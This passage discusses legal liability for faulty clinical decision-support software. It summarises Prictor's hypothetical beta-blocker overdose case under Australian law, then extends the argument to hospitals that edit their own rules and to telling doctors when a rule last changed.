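In *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, Prictor (2022) considers a hypothetical case under Australian law. A program fails to recognise that a patient's drug is partly a beta blocker, so it recommends adding a beta blocker. The doctor follows the advice, and the patient dies of an overdose. Prictor concludes that a court would probably find that the doctor had breached their duty, because such programs are meant to support a doctor's judgement and doctors should know that the programs can be wrong. Suing the developer would be harder, because the patient's family would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care.

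Prictor's analysis leaves out the hospital's liability, which matters more when the hospital's own expert wrote the faulty rule. The hospital would then find it harder to blame the vendor, because it is both the user of the software and the source of the mistake. The edit log would probably become evidence, whether it recorded a careful review or a dangerous edit that nobody else had read.

The doctor who receives the comment has the least information about it. In Prictor's example, the developer does not tell doctors how it tested the program or when it last updated the program. A laboratory that edits its own rules can do better by showing the date of the latest change next to the comment, with the phone number of a pathologist who can explain it.
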